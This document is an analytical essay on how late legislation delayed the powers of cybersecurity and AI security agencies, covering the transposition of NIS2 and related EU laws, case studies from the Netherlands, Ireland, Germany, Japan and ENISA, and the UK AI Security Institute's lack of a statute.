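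Spain's cabinet approved a draft law in January 2025, according to ESMARTCITY (2025). A year later the draft had not reached parliament. López-Lapuente and Montilla Castile (2026), in *NIS2 Implementation in the EU*, reported that the government was using an urgent procedure and expected to submit it in the first quarter of 2026. Parliament was then dissolved ahead of an election on 29 November. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills that lapsed as a result. The next parliament can consider them only if someone reintroduces them, so Spain will probably have to restart the parliamentary process.

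Germany had already lost its NIS2 bill in a similar way. The governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, before parliament had passed the bill, and the next government had to submit a new one. That law took effect on 6 December 2025, 415 days after the transposition deadline.

The Netherlands is the only one of the four referred countries known to have a full NIS2 law in force. Its Senate passed the law on 7 July 2026, one day before the Commission announced the referral. Gemeente.nu's *Cyberbeveiligingswet en Wet weerbaarheid kritieke entiteiten treden op 15 augustus in werking* (2026) reported that the law took effect on 15 August, which was 667 days after the transposition deadline.

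### What a country lacks without the law

NIS2 requires national authorities to have the power to inspect organisations, order security audits, issue binding instructions and impose fines. For the most important category of organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Organisations must manage their cyber risks and give authorities the details needed for a national register. They must also send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

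A country that has not transposed NIS2 cannot enforce these duties from the text of the directive alone. In Kolpinghuis Nijmegen (1987), Dutch prosecutors had charged a café business with selling carbonated tap water as mineral water, relying partly on a directive that the Netherlands had not yet transposed. The Court of Justice held that a government cannot use an untransposed directive against a private party in this way.

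Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, is stricter on companies in Spain. It argues that they cannot rely on the country's delay to protect them, because courts and regulators should interpret existing Spanish law in line with NIS2 where possible. This interpretation may affect what a judge regards as adequate security, but it cannot create the new central supervisor that Spain's draft law proposes, and it is a weak basis for fining a company that no Spanish cybersecurity law yet covers.

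NIS2 repealed the EU's first cybersecurity directive, adopted in 2016, from 18 October 2024. But the national laws that had transposed the 2016 directive stayed in force until each country changed them. Under those laws, operators of essential services such as electricity and hospitals still had to protect their systems and report serious incidents, and national response teams continued to help victims.

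The old laws covered far fewer organisations. In France they applied to roughly 500, while the new bill covers more than 18,000, according to RTL's *15.000 entreprises concernées, débats sur le chiffrement* (2026). The missing law therefore matters most for organisations that authorities have never supervised. These organisations can ask for advice and report attacks voluntarily, but a company that prefers to hide a breach has little reason to report it.

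*Projet de loi NIS 2* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the French bill would allow ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, to require an organisation to tell the public about an attack, or to make the announcement itself. ANSSI cannot rely on consent instead, because the power is meant for cases where an organisation refuses. For this function, a delay in the law is therefore almost the same as a lack of capability.

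A country that misses the NIS2 deadline may already permit scanning under an older law, as Germany did, so the delay alone does not show whether its national response team can scan.

### The directive on critical entities

EU governments also had until 17 October 2024 to transpose a directive on the resilience of critical entities, which covers threats such as sabotage and natural disasters. On 29 April 2026, 559 days after the deadline, the Commission referred Bulgaria, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden to court over it. The European Commission's *Commission decides to refer Bulgaria, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain* (2026) and Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU* both give this date and list. Forrester's *Brussels Takes Seven Member States To Court Over CER* (2026) instead dates the referral to 7 May.

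France, the Netherlands and Spain were in court over both directives. A country's two delays can be linked, so these should not be counted as six separate failures. France put both directives into one bill, so the dispute over encryption also held up its rules on physical resilience. The Dutch Senate passed separate laws for the two directives on the same day.

Ireland and Sweden are better evidence that the same government can transpose two directives at different speeds. Irish ministers transposed the critical-entities directive through delegated legislation in October 2024, when their NIS2 bill was still an outline that would not be published as a bill for more than two years. In Sweden the cybersecurity law came first, taking effect in January 2026, and three months later the Commission referred the country to court over the critical-entities directive. A country's general competence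 or attitude to the EU cannot explain differences like these. The choice of legal instrument explains some of the Irish difference, although the cybersecurity rules were also more extensive.

Delay under one directive can also weaken the other. Governments had to identify their critical entities by 17 July 2026, and NIS2 automatically places those entities in its most closely supervised category. Spain's Congreso de los Diputados published the *Proyecto de Ley de protección y resiliencia de las entidades críticas* (2026) on 27 March, less than four months before the deadline. If identification is late, supervisors can still find many important organisations by sector and size, but they may miss a smaller company on which an essential service depends.

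### National law for an EU regulation

An EU regulation applies without transposition, but national authorities may still need legislation before they can enforce it. DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, required governments to notify their rules on penalties and enforcement by 17 January 2025. Spain, France and Latvia had not notified all of these rules by July 2026, when the European Commission opened proceedings. Banks in those countries already had duties under DORA, but the national rules for punishing breaches were incomplete or had not been notified.

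The AI Act created a similar problem. Each member state had to designate at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on sale or in use, and a notifying authority approves and monitors the bodies that certify some high-risk systems. Member states also had to set rules on penalties.

Most of the 27 EU member states missed the deadline. Denmark met it with a law that took effect that day. Italy's parliament passed its law in September 2025, and the German cabinet did not approve a bill until February 2026. The number of countries that have acted since depends on whether one counts a government announcement, a formal designation or a law that gives the authority its powers. Ireland designated a group of existing regulators in 2025, then prepared a separate bill for a new AI office and a full enforcement system.

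This gap has a limited effect on the most advanced models, because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself. It matters more for AI systems that employers, hospitals or police buy and use. If such a system causes harm in a country that hasn't empowered an authority, the AI Act may prohibit the conduct while nobody there has clear power to investigate or impose a fine.

### What statistical studies found

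Since the early 2000s, political scientists have tried to separate the causes of late transposition. Ellen Mastenbroek's *Surviving the Deadline* (2003) examined more than 200 directives that the Netherlands transposed in the 1990s. She used survival analysis, which estimates how likely an unfinished case is to finish at each point in time. Nearly 60% of the directives were transposed late. Transposition took longer through acts of parliament than through rules that ministers could make themselves, and its speed also varied between ministries.

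Part of that difference may arise because governments tend to use acts of parliament for large or disputed changes, which would take longer under any procedure. Moving such a change into a ministerial regulation might therefore save less time than the raw comparison implies.

Michael Kaeding's *Determinants of Transposition Delay in the European Union* (2006) covered a decade of transport directives in nine member states. He found that elections during the transposition period, the number of political actors who had to agree, and features of the directive itself all helped explain delay. In *Troubles with Transposition?* (2009), Thomas König and Brooke Luetgert studied a much larger sample of more than a thousand directives across 15 member states. They found that political disagreement contributed to delay, as did domestic institutions that make decisions harder to reach.

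These studies differ in their countries, periods and statistical models, so their estimates do not give a standard delay in months for an election or an act of parliament. In 2012 Mariyana Angelova, Tanja Dannwolf and König compared the results of dozens of compliance studies. The two best-supported explanations for compliance problems were a poor fit between a directive and a country's existing policies, and national institutions that made decisions difficult.

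Both explanations are plausible for NIS2. The directive brought thousands of organisations under supervision for the first time, and the French and Spanish bills depended on unstable parliaments. Neither shows that the cyber agencies were unprepared, because the studies measure what legislatures and ministries did.

Official notifications can also make transposition look faster than it was. For *Complying with Europe* (2005), Gerda Falkner, Oliver Treib, Miriam Hartlapp and Simone Leiber studied how 15 countries transposed six labour-law directives. They read the national laws and interviewed people involved instead of accepting notifications as proof. In more than two-thirds of cases, national law did not essentially meet the directive's requirements until at least two years after the deadline. The sample was small and covered only labour law.

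### From late notification to missing capability

Latvia shows how far the Commission's list can differ from an agency's legal position. Its cybersecurity law took effect on 1 September 2024, before the NIS2 deadline, but the Commission sent Latvia a letter and a reasoned opinion because transposition was incomplete. The government adopted detailed minimum security requirements only in mid-2025, though the authorities already had part of their legal basis under the 2024 law.

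Austria's parliament passed its NIS2 law in December 2025, but the law did not take effect until 1 October 2026, 714 days after the transposition deadline. The Commission did not refer Austria to court in July, although the new powers were not yet in force. It did refer the Netherlands, whose authorities received their powers 47 days before Austria's did. The date a law takes effect is therefore more useful for studying agency powers than the date of notification or referral.

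Authority delay runs from official recognition of a need, so the transposition deadline is also a poor starting point for measuring it. The Commission had recognised the need by December 2020, when it proposed NIS2. The transposition deadline came 46 months later, so even a country that met the deadline would have waited almost four years. The Dutch law took effect 22 months after the deadline, making the Dutch authority delay about 68 months. The infringement record covers only the last third of that period.

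The harm caused by late transposition is hard to measure from records of cyberattacks. ENISA counted thousands of incidents in the year to June 2025, but countries with a new reporting duty will tend to record more attacks than countries without one, so a simple comparison could make the countries that transposed on time look less secure. Researchers would need a measure that does not depend on reporting duties, such as how quickly organisations fix the same known weakness in internet-facing systems.

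The Dutch register is a small test of how much preparation can happen before a law applies. *Helft organisaties mist deadline registratie Cyberbeveiligingswet (NIS2)* (Monterie, 2026) reports that 2,942 of an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 organisations (29% to 37%) had registered by the evening of 13 August 2026, two days before registration became compulsory. The register was ready, and a substantial minority of organisations used it without a legal duty, but most did not, despite nearly 22 months of extra time since the EU deadline.

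The legal duty did not immediately close the gap either. *Helft NIS2-organisaties mist deadline* (Monterie, 2026) reported on 19 August that more than half of the organisations were still unregistered. Some of these may have had good security anyway, and some registered organisations may not yet have done any serious work. *Voldoen aan NIS2 is niet hetzelfde als voorbereid zijn* (Visser, 2026) makes a related distinction in its title, which translates as "complying with NIS2 is not the same as being prepared".

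In France the build-up will take longer. Musset (2026), in *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations*, reported a target of full compliance by the end of 2028. The years of parliamentary delay will set back security improvements by almost as long if organisations wait for the final law before they begin, but by less if many have prepared since 2024. We cannot tell from the French vote which is true, but the number of organisations ready to register and report on the law's first day would be useful evidence.

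## Cybersecurity agencies that waited for a law

Histories of individual agencies sometimes record what the agencies could already do on the day their laws took effect, which transposition dates do not show. Authorities in the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany and Japan worked for years without a power that their governments had said they needed. ENISA had its founding law from the start but had to operate while a court considered whether that law was valid.

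### The Netherlands

The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) knew of vulnerable companies that it believed it could not lawfully warn. The problem became visible in 2019 with Pulse Secure, a product that lets employees connect to their employer's network remotely. The manufacturer released a fix for a serious flaw in April, but in August researchers scanning the internet still found several hundred vulnerable servers in the Netherlands. The NCSC could send specific warnings to government bodies and to operators of vital services such as drinking water, but it had no such channel to most other companies.

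On 17 December 2019 Citrix, whose software does a similar job, also disclosed a flaw. Attackers got into some systems before thousands of users had heard of it, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Fundamental intervention is needed to ensure Dutch digital safety and security*. The Board, an independent body that investigates disasters, found that the NCSC had directly alerted only the national government and vital operators because it saw "no legal mandate" to alert anyone else. The centre did publish general advice, and in January 2020 it told organisations to consider switching off their Citrix servers, but companies had to notice the advice and work out that it applied to them.

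The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) needed a specific statutory task before it could pass on personal data, ministers explained in the memorandum attached to the Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Wet beveiliging netwerk- en informatiesystemen* (2022), a bill before the lower house. This restricted its warnings, because a useful warning tells the owner which machine is vulnerable and so contains IP addresses, domain names or email addresses, which can be personal data. The NCSC had that task for government bodies and vital operators. When it came across weaknesses elsewhere, it could only inform certain intermediaries, such as the emergency response team for healthcare, which then warned their own members.

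This arrangement failed in two ways. Some organisations had no go-between, including companies that stored and transported COVID-19 vaccines, so the NCSC could not tell them about threats to their own systems. Another article of the act barred the NCSC from giving some go-betweens any confidential data that identified a company. In practice, the ban often covered the IP addresses that parliament had meant them to receive. Ministers described this effect as unintended.

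Volunteers filled part of the gap. In January 2020, members of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a new group of security researchers, scanned for exposed Citrix servers and emailed the owners. The volunteers could send warnings that a government agency could not, because EU data-protection law lets private bodies process personal data for a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. Public authorities carrying out their tasks cannot rely on that ground. Dutch companies also started their own alarm system in 2021. According to a newspaper headline that ministers cited in their memorandum, they did so because the government was too slow.

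The Safety Board published its report on 16 December 2021, almost exactly two years after the Citrix disclosure. Its chairman, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, concluded that no national structure existed to warn all potential victims in time, as the HSD Foundation's *Fundamental Intervention Necessary for Dutch Digital Safety* (2021) reported. The reform had begun before the report. Ministers told parliament about the planned bill during the 2020–21 parliamentary year and, according to the IT magazine Computable, submitted it in April 2022. The Government of the Netherlands' *More ways for the NCSC to share information on threats and incidents* (2022) gives 1 December 2022 as the date from which the centre could share threat information more widely.

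The NCSC had little to build and could use the new power immediately, because it already held the data as a by-product of its work for government and vital operators. Security Management's *Meer mogelijkheden NCSC om dreigingsinformatie te delen* reported that the centre's director, Hans de Vries, was glad the change had finally come. The NCSC's case is the clearest of the five because the missing legal basis was almost the only thing preventing the warnings.

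Even so, parliament kept the new power narrow. The NCSC may warn an organisation directly only if the threat could seriously disrupt its services and no go-between can pass the message on. One reason ministers gave was limited capacity, since regular warnings to everyone could crowd out the centre's work for government and vital operators. A shortage of staff therefore helped determine how much legal authority the centre received, so law and capacity were not separate causes in this case.

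A second bill gave the economy minister a similar role for ordinary businesses. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, agreed that the minister needed a statutory basis to process and share personal data, but asked why this required a separate act. Its advice appears in the Staatscourant (2023), the Dutch official gazette.

Warnings do not always prevent harm. In July 2025 a new Citrix flaw left the Dutch public prosecution service largely cut off from its systems. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that the NCSC had sent warnings in June and early July, and that the justice ministry said it had installed the recommended patches, which did not fully remove the flaw. Earlier warnings might have protected some companies in 2020, but nobody can say how many would have acted on them.

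### Ireland

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has operated since 2011 as part of a government department. It has no statute of its own, though ministerial rules made in 2018 gave it some functions under the first EU cybersecurity directive.

On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted much of the Irish health service's computer network. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper records. The attackers had been inside the network for eight weeks. A review by the consultancy PwC, published that December, found that the health service had no senior official responsible for cybersecurity and ran many outdated computers, and that its staff had not properly followed up early signs of the intrusion.

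A statute for the cyber centre would probably have made little difference to any of this. The centre was free to advise the health service before the attack and helped it afterwards. It had only about 25 staff and no permanent director. In July 2021 the government approved 20 more posts within 18 months and a total of 70 within five years. It promised a statute at the same time, but hiring did not have to wait for it.

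The statute took far longer. Ministers approved the drafting of a bill on 24 July 2024, three years after the promise, according to the Government of Ireland's *General Scheme of the National Cyber Security Bill 2024* (2024). The bill will also transpose NIS2 and is meant to clarify the centre's mandate.

By putting so much into one bill, the government gave opponents more to object to than a bill confined to the centre's existing advisory work would have. Philip Lee's *Recent observations on the National Cyber Security Bill 2024 & NIS2* (2025) identified several provisions that go far beyond what the directive requires. Two civil-liberties groups told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that parts of the bill could affect privacy and data-protection rights, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Concerns on ‘bulk collection’ of data in bill* (2025). Their objections may well be sound,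 and European human-rights law would require clear limits on such powers anyway.

The centre has continued work that depends on consent. On 30 June 2026 it published guidance on how public bodies can adopt AI securely, as Cork Safety Alerts' *New NCSC Guidelines to Help Secure AI Adoption in Public Service* (2026) reported. It still cannot make organisations comply. The law firm Matheson, in its 2026 note *Cyberattacks are an imminent threat during Ireland's EU presidency*, hoped that the bill would give the centre enforcement powers to deal with threats that include increasingly sophisticated AI models. Ireland's six-month presidency of the EU Council ends in December 2026, before those powers are likely to take effect.

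### Germany

The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) gained an express power to scan for vulnerable systems in May 2021, about two years after the interior ministry circulated its first draft of the law. Until then it could use other people's scan results. In March 2021, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, the BSI used data from Shodan, a commercial search engine for internet-connected devices. Tens of thousands of German servers appeared open to attack in that data, and the BSI wrote to more than 9,000 companies. German law already allowed it to warn private firms, which the Dutch centre could not yet do. Because Shodan had done the scanning, the lack of a scanning power probably harmed Germany less than one might expect from a two-year wait.

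A much older problem is that the German constitution leaves most of the work of averting dangers to the 16 federal states, so the BSI can assist a state authority that asks for help but cannot take on a permanent national role. Gillhuber, in *Faeser wants to amend the Basic Law*, reported a proposal by Nancy Faeser, then interior minister, to make the BSI the central office for fighting cyberattacks. The federal police and domestic intelligence agencies already have such a role in their own fields. A constitutional amendment requires two-thirds of the votes in both chambers of parliament, and Faeser's coalition collapsed without passing one. In the meantime, the BSI signed cooperation agreements with individual states.

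The states do want federal help. In 2025 a federal bill would have removed the BSI's task of supporting state police and state intelligence services. The Bundesrat (2025), the chamber in which the state governments sit, asked to keep that task in the law. Others doubt that the BSI is the right body for a larger role. The detectives' union, BDK, argued that powers to repel attacks belong with the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), which the constitution already recognises as a central office and which has experience using coercive powers. This disagreement is partly about what the constitution allows, so a federal statute cannot fully settle it.

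Parliament moved faster on active cyber defence, which means interfering with attackers' systems as well as protecting one's own. German politicians had argued about it since at least 2017. The cabinet adopted key points on 27 August 2025 and a full draft on 27 May 2026, according to the trade association Bitkom (2026). The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the law on 12 November with the votes of the governing parties. *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reported the upper chamber's approval eight days later. Ministers took nine months to turn the key points into a draft, and parliament took about six more to approve it.

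The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), the government's original bill, would let the BKA and the federal police forbid someone to operate a dangerous computer system, redirect or block its traffic, and read, change or delete data involved in an attack. To do this in a private person's computer without consent, the federal police would have to face an urgent danger to an important interest and obtain a court order. Judicial control need not delay the response to an attack, because in an emergency senior officers could issue the order themselves, though it would lapse unless a court confirmed it within three days.

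The staff will arrive much later than the law. The government estimated that the work would need 264 people at the BKA, 90 posts at the federal police and 21 at the BSI. The BSI's increase runs until 2030, and the federal police's runs from 2027 to 2031. The government wrote that the federal police could not do the job properly just by reordering priorities. Existing officers may be able to handle some cases from the first day, but the full capability will probably come several years after the vote.

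Opposition parties criticised the law's timing and its division of labour. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens said the law came too late and created "counterproductive duplicate structures", according to *Aktive Cyberabwehr* (Knauth, 2026). Steffen Janich of the far-right AfD wanted the BSI alone to hold the powers. The Bundestag's research service noted in a 2026 paper that cross-border measures raise questions under the constitutional ban on acts that disturb peace between nations. Since attackers often use servers abroad, German officials may find the new powers hardest to use in the cases that most require them.

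Germany is also late with a law to supervise manufacturers under an EU regulation on connected products. The regulation has required manufacturers to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since September 2026. Seyfferth (2026), in *Cyberresilienz-Gesetz*, reported at the start of November that the German law, which would make the BSI the supervisor, with 141 posts, was still a draft. Companies therefore had to report before Germany had fully empowered anyone to check that they did. The delay matters less because most of the regulation's requirements apply only from December 2027.

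In October 2026 the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, again asked for more rules, this time for AI developers. Plattner accused them of being lax about security and said that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The proposed regulation would settle who owns an AI system, what job it has and what it may do. The BSI needs no new power to call for such rules publicly, but it cannot impose them itself. A German statute may not be the remedy, since the EU has already given the Commission the main enforcement role for general-purpose models.

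### Japan

Japan's government committed itself to active cyber defence in its National Security Strategy of December 2022, which called for the state to detect serious attacks early and disable the servers behind them. Until then, the authorities had relied on voluntary information-sharing and on investigating attacks afterwards.

The government needed new laws for both steps. Disabling a server means entering somebody's computer without permission. Detecting an attack early means examining communications, and Article 21 of the Japanese constitution protects their secrecy. A panel of experts began work on these questions in June 2024, 18 months after the strategy, and reported that November. The cabinet approved the bills in February 2025, and parliament passed them just over three months later.

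Legislators dealt with Article 21 by restricting what officials may look at. The government may analyse technical data such as IP addresses, commands and transmission times, but not the content of private messages, according to *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense*. An independent commission supervises the work. *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026), an agency report carried by Adnkronos, describes concerns that peacetime monitoring could still violate the constitution.

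The law then came into effect in stages. *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), a study of the two acts by the security company Recorded Future, lists them. The government reorganised its central cyber institutions in July 2025 and set up the supervisory commission in April 2026. On 1 October 2026, operators of critical infrastructure became legally required to report incidents, and the police and armed forces gained the power to neutralise attackers' systems. The rules on communications data must take effect by 23 November 2027, two and a half years after the government promulgated the acts.

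For almost 14 months, Japanese officials will be able to disable a hostile server but will lack the new source of data that could help them find it. Recorded Future expects the main difficulty to be connecting clues from victims, suppliers and foreign companies quickly enough to recognise a wider campaign. A statute can make this analysis and coordination easier but cannot solve the problem.

The new powers were barely a month old in early November, when the government announced an emergency package after intruders had got into the systems of dozens of companies and government agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026). The intrusions are little evidence of whether the powers work, because the powers were so new and officials could not yet use the communications data. On the day operations began, TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始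 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) had raised the question of how much they would achieve.

### ENISA

The EU's legislators founded ENISA in March 2004, 13 months after the Commission proposed it. Britain challenged the founding regulation in case C-217/04, arguing that legislators had used the wrong treaty article, not that the EU could never have such an agency. The choice of article determined who could block the agency.

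Legislators had relied on Article 95 of the treaty then in force, which let them harmonise national laws for the single market. It required only a qualified majority of governments and gave the European Parliament an equal say. Britain argued for Article 308, a reserve power for matters the treaty did not otherwise cover. Under that article, every government had to agree and Parliament was only consulted, as Out-Law News explained. A single government could therefore have vetoed ENISA.

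The European Court of Justice rejected the challenge in *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v European Parliament* (2 May 2006). It accepted that single-market legislation could create a body that supported harmonisation without itself harmonising anything, because ENISA's tasks were closely connected with existing EU rules on electronic communications.

ENISA began full operations in September 2005, about 18 months after its founding regulation took effect and eight months before the court ruled on its legal basis. That basis was in dispute for nearly all of those 18 months, but the delay seems to have come from the ordinary work of setting up an agency, including a move to Crete. An EU act remains valid unless the court annuls it, so ENISA's staff could keep working. Officials with no statute are in a weaker position than those whose statute is being challenged.

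The agency's mandate was also temporary for its first 15 years. It initially ran for five years. Legislators extended it in 2008 and 2011 and replaced it in 2013 with a seven-year mandate, each time before the existing one expired, so no lapse interrupted ENISA's work. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 made the mandate permanent. A fixed end date can still make it harder to plan long projects and recruit specialists, but the renewal dates alone don't show how much time, if any, ENISA lost that way.

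ENISA's longest-lasting limit comes from the EU treaties rather than from a delay in legislation. The treaties leave national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, and the 2019 act repeats this reservation. ENISA can help national response teams that ask for assistance, but it cannot take over an incident from an unwilling government. EU legislators can expand ENISA's services within this limit, but only a change to the treaties could give the agency authority over national security.

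In January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would revise ENISA's mandate and expand its operational support. In August, the law firm SZA's *Update zur Cybersicherheit* (2026) still described the act as a draft and emphasised its common framework for supply-chain security and certification. ENISA can meanwhile continue under its permanent mandate, whereas before 2019 it would eventually have closed without agreement on a renewal.

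### How long each stage took

The count in the table starts from the earliest clear date on which a government or the Commission recognised the need. For the Netherlands, that date falls somewhere in the 2020–21 parliamentary year, so the Dutch figure is a minimum. The last column shows how long people waited after the power took effect, excluding any preparation an agency completed earlier.

| Function | Need recognised | Power in force | Authority delay | Further wait before it worked |
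|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch warnings to more organisations | By September 2021 | December 2022 | At least 14 months | Little or none |
| Statute for the Irish cyber centre | July 2021 | Not by early December 2026 | More than 64 months | Not yet known |
| German scanning power | Spring 2019 | May 2021 | About 26 months | No clear date |
| German active defence | August 2025 | Both chambers approved it in November 2026 | About 15 months to the final vote | Staffing to grow until 2031 |
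| Japanese neutralisation of servers | December 2022 | October 2026 | About 45 months | Too early to judge |
| Japanese analysis of communications | December 2022 | Due by November 2027 | Up to 59 months | Not yet known |
| Founding of ENISA | February 2003 | March 2004 | 13 months | About 18 months |

The Dutch wait was 35 months measured from the Citrix disclosure, but less than 12 measured from the Safety Board's report. German active defence would look far slower counting from the first political arguments about it in 2017, but those arguments were about whether the state should have the power at all, which is different from a delay in carrying out a decision.

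In most of these cases, the bill spent more time in ministries than in parliament. Dutch ministers submitted theirs 28 months after the Citrix disclosure, and parliament and the final formalities took about eight more. Japan's cabinet took 26 months to produce its bills, which parliament passed in three. Ireland's government had still not published a full bill more than five years after promising one. The pattern is not universal, since France's NIS2 bill spent two years in parliament. But faster parliamentary procedure would have saved little time in the Netherlands or Japan, and almost none so far in Ireland.

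Japan also shows that the split between authority delay and build-up delay is partly a matter of classification. Parliament passed the law in May 2025 but postponed the neutralisation power by more than 16 months. Those months count as authority delay because no officer could lawfully use the power. Yet the government needed some of that time to set up the supervisory commission and prepare its staff. If the power had taken effect at once, there might have been nobody ready to use it and no independent body to supervise it.

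### What known failures leave out

Four of these five cases are well known partly because of an alarming attack or a long political dispute. Journalists wrote about the Dutch centre because attackers had broken into companies it had not warned. An agency that received a useful power two years before needing it would have attracted no such attention, and probably no official inquiry. Choosing cases this way, which social scientists call selecting on the outcome, makes legal gaps look more common and more harmful than they would in a random sample of agencies.

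It also makes the cause look clearer than it was. Once an inquiry has identified a missing mandate, people tend to use it to explain earlier events. PwC's findings on the Irish attack point mainly to failings inside the health service, but the attack could easily be attributed to a missing mandate because the government promised a statute two months later. The agencies involved may also prefer that explanation, since lacking legal authority is less embarrassing than failing to respond to an alarm.

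There is some bias in the other direction, because a workaround can easily hide a gap, as the German warnings of March 2021 suggest. If Shodan had not existed, the BSI's lack of an express power to scan might have become as well known as the Dutch problem.

A fairer sample would start with statutes rather than failures. Researchers could take every new function in, say, ten national cybersecurity laws and record when the government first asked for it, when the power took effect and when an outsider could first see it in use. The sample would then include unremarkable successes, as well as functions that remained unused long after the law permitted them.

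### When the law came first

The EU's vulnerability database is one such function. NIS2 assigned it directly to ENISA, so the agency did not have to wait for any country to transpose the directive. The Commission proposed a vulnerability registry in December 2020, and the directive entered into force in January 2023. ENISA opened the database to the public in May 2025. The authority delay was about 25 months, slightly shorter than the roughly 28 months ENISA then took to launch the database.

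Those dates don't show what caused the second wait, but it cannot have been a missing legal basis. ENISA had to design the service and connect it with other sources while taking on further work under new EU laws. It may also have had less reason to hurry, because companies around the world already used a catalogue of vulnerabilities that the US government paid for. An earlier law would have helped only if ENISA had also had the people and money to begin earlier.

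ENISA's founding followed the same pattern on a larger scale, taking 13 months to pass the law and 18 to set up the agency. Germany's active defence will probably follow it too, if hiring really continues until 2031. All three involve building something new, whether an agency, a database or teams of specialists, while the Dutch centre only had to send information it already held. This difference may be the best guide to how much a missing law will delay an AI security body. A team that already tests models and has found a dangerous weakness could use a new power to warn the affected companies within days. A government that wants to inspect developers' data centres without their consent would still have to recruit and equip inspectors after parliament gave them the right to enter.

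## The UK AI Security Institute and its missing statutory powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could probably exercise some new legal powers almost immediately, because it already has researchers, equipment and three years of practice in testing models. It has no statute of its own, and in early December 2026 it still could not require a developer to hand over a model. Ministers chose to set it up this way in 2023. They have since promised legislation twice, and have come closest to delivering it with a cybersecurity bill that they first drafted for other purposes.

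### A taskforce inside a department

The government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding, and put it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. That November the government turned the taskforce into the institute. This took about seven months, while passing ENISA's founding law and launching the agency took more than two and a half years.

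Ministers could act quickly because the institute was part of a department and used that department's civil servants, contracts and budget. Ministers' common-law powers let the institute recruit researchers and negotiate with developers without waiting for Parliament.

The institute hired staff faster than it gained access to models through voluntary agreements. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle that governments should help test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had still not given the institute pre-release access. The institute and its US counterpart published their first joint pre-release test in November 2024, a year after the summit. A power to compel access might have shortened the delay, though the institute was also still recruiting for much of that year.

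The arrangement gave the institute no authority over anyone outside government. It could not compel access to a model, require a company to report an incident or stop a release.

Ministers can easily change a body that they can create by announcement. They did not need Parliament's approval in February 2025 when they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

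### Two promises of legislation

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, ministers said they would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. In early 2025 the government also committed to putting the institute on a statutory footing.

The two promises are separate. An Act could make the institute a permanent body, list its functions and protect its right to publish without giving it power over developers. Parliament could also impose duties on developers and have another regulator enforce them. By early December 2026 the government had kept neither promise, more than 28 months after making the first and almost two years after making the second.

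Politics explains at least part of the wait. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed their AI bill to stay close to the new US administration, and in June that they had put it off again in favour of a more comprehensive one. Neither report suggested that officials did not know how to draft the law. Hostility to the institute is also an unlikely reason. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham, the Labour prime minister, calls the institute "a global asset" and credits his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with establishing it.

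In July 2026 the government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over at least some of its policy area, while DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) went out in September under the culture department's initials. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT on the page announcing de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

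The institute continued testing after the reorganisation, examining a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, four months after its department was abolished. A unit with no statutory basis can move between ministries with little legal work, but a government that lost interest in the institute could close it just as easily.

### A cybersecurity bill without AI developers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had a separate origin. The government announced it in the same King's Speech of July 2024 and introduced it 16 months later. It amends 2018 regulations that implemented the first EU cybersecurity directive while Britain was still a member. NIS2, the directive's successor, does not bind Britain now that it has left the EU, but the bill covers many of the same subjects.

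Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reports that ministers introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, MPs debated its principles on 6 January 2026, and its committee stage was on 3 February. The bill then had to be carried over into the parliamentary session that began in May. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a note on the Commons debate of 16 June, records that MPs rejected a call for a digital sovereignty strategy by 255 votes to 77. With that majority, ministers could probably have added duties for AI developers at this stage.

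The bill mainly covers organisations that other people depend on. It toughens the rules for critical services and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes a reporting system with the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines as NIS2. Reports go to the relevant regulator and to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber attacks. Training AI models would not by itself require a company to report.

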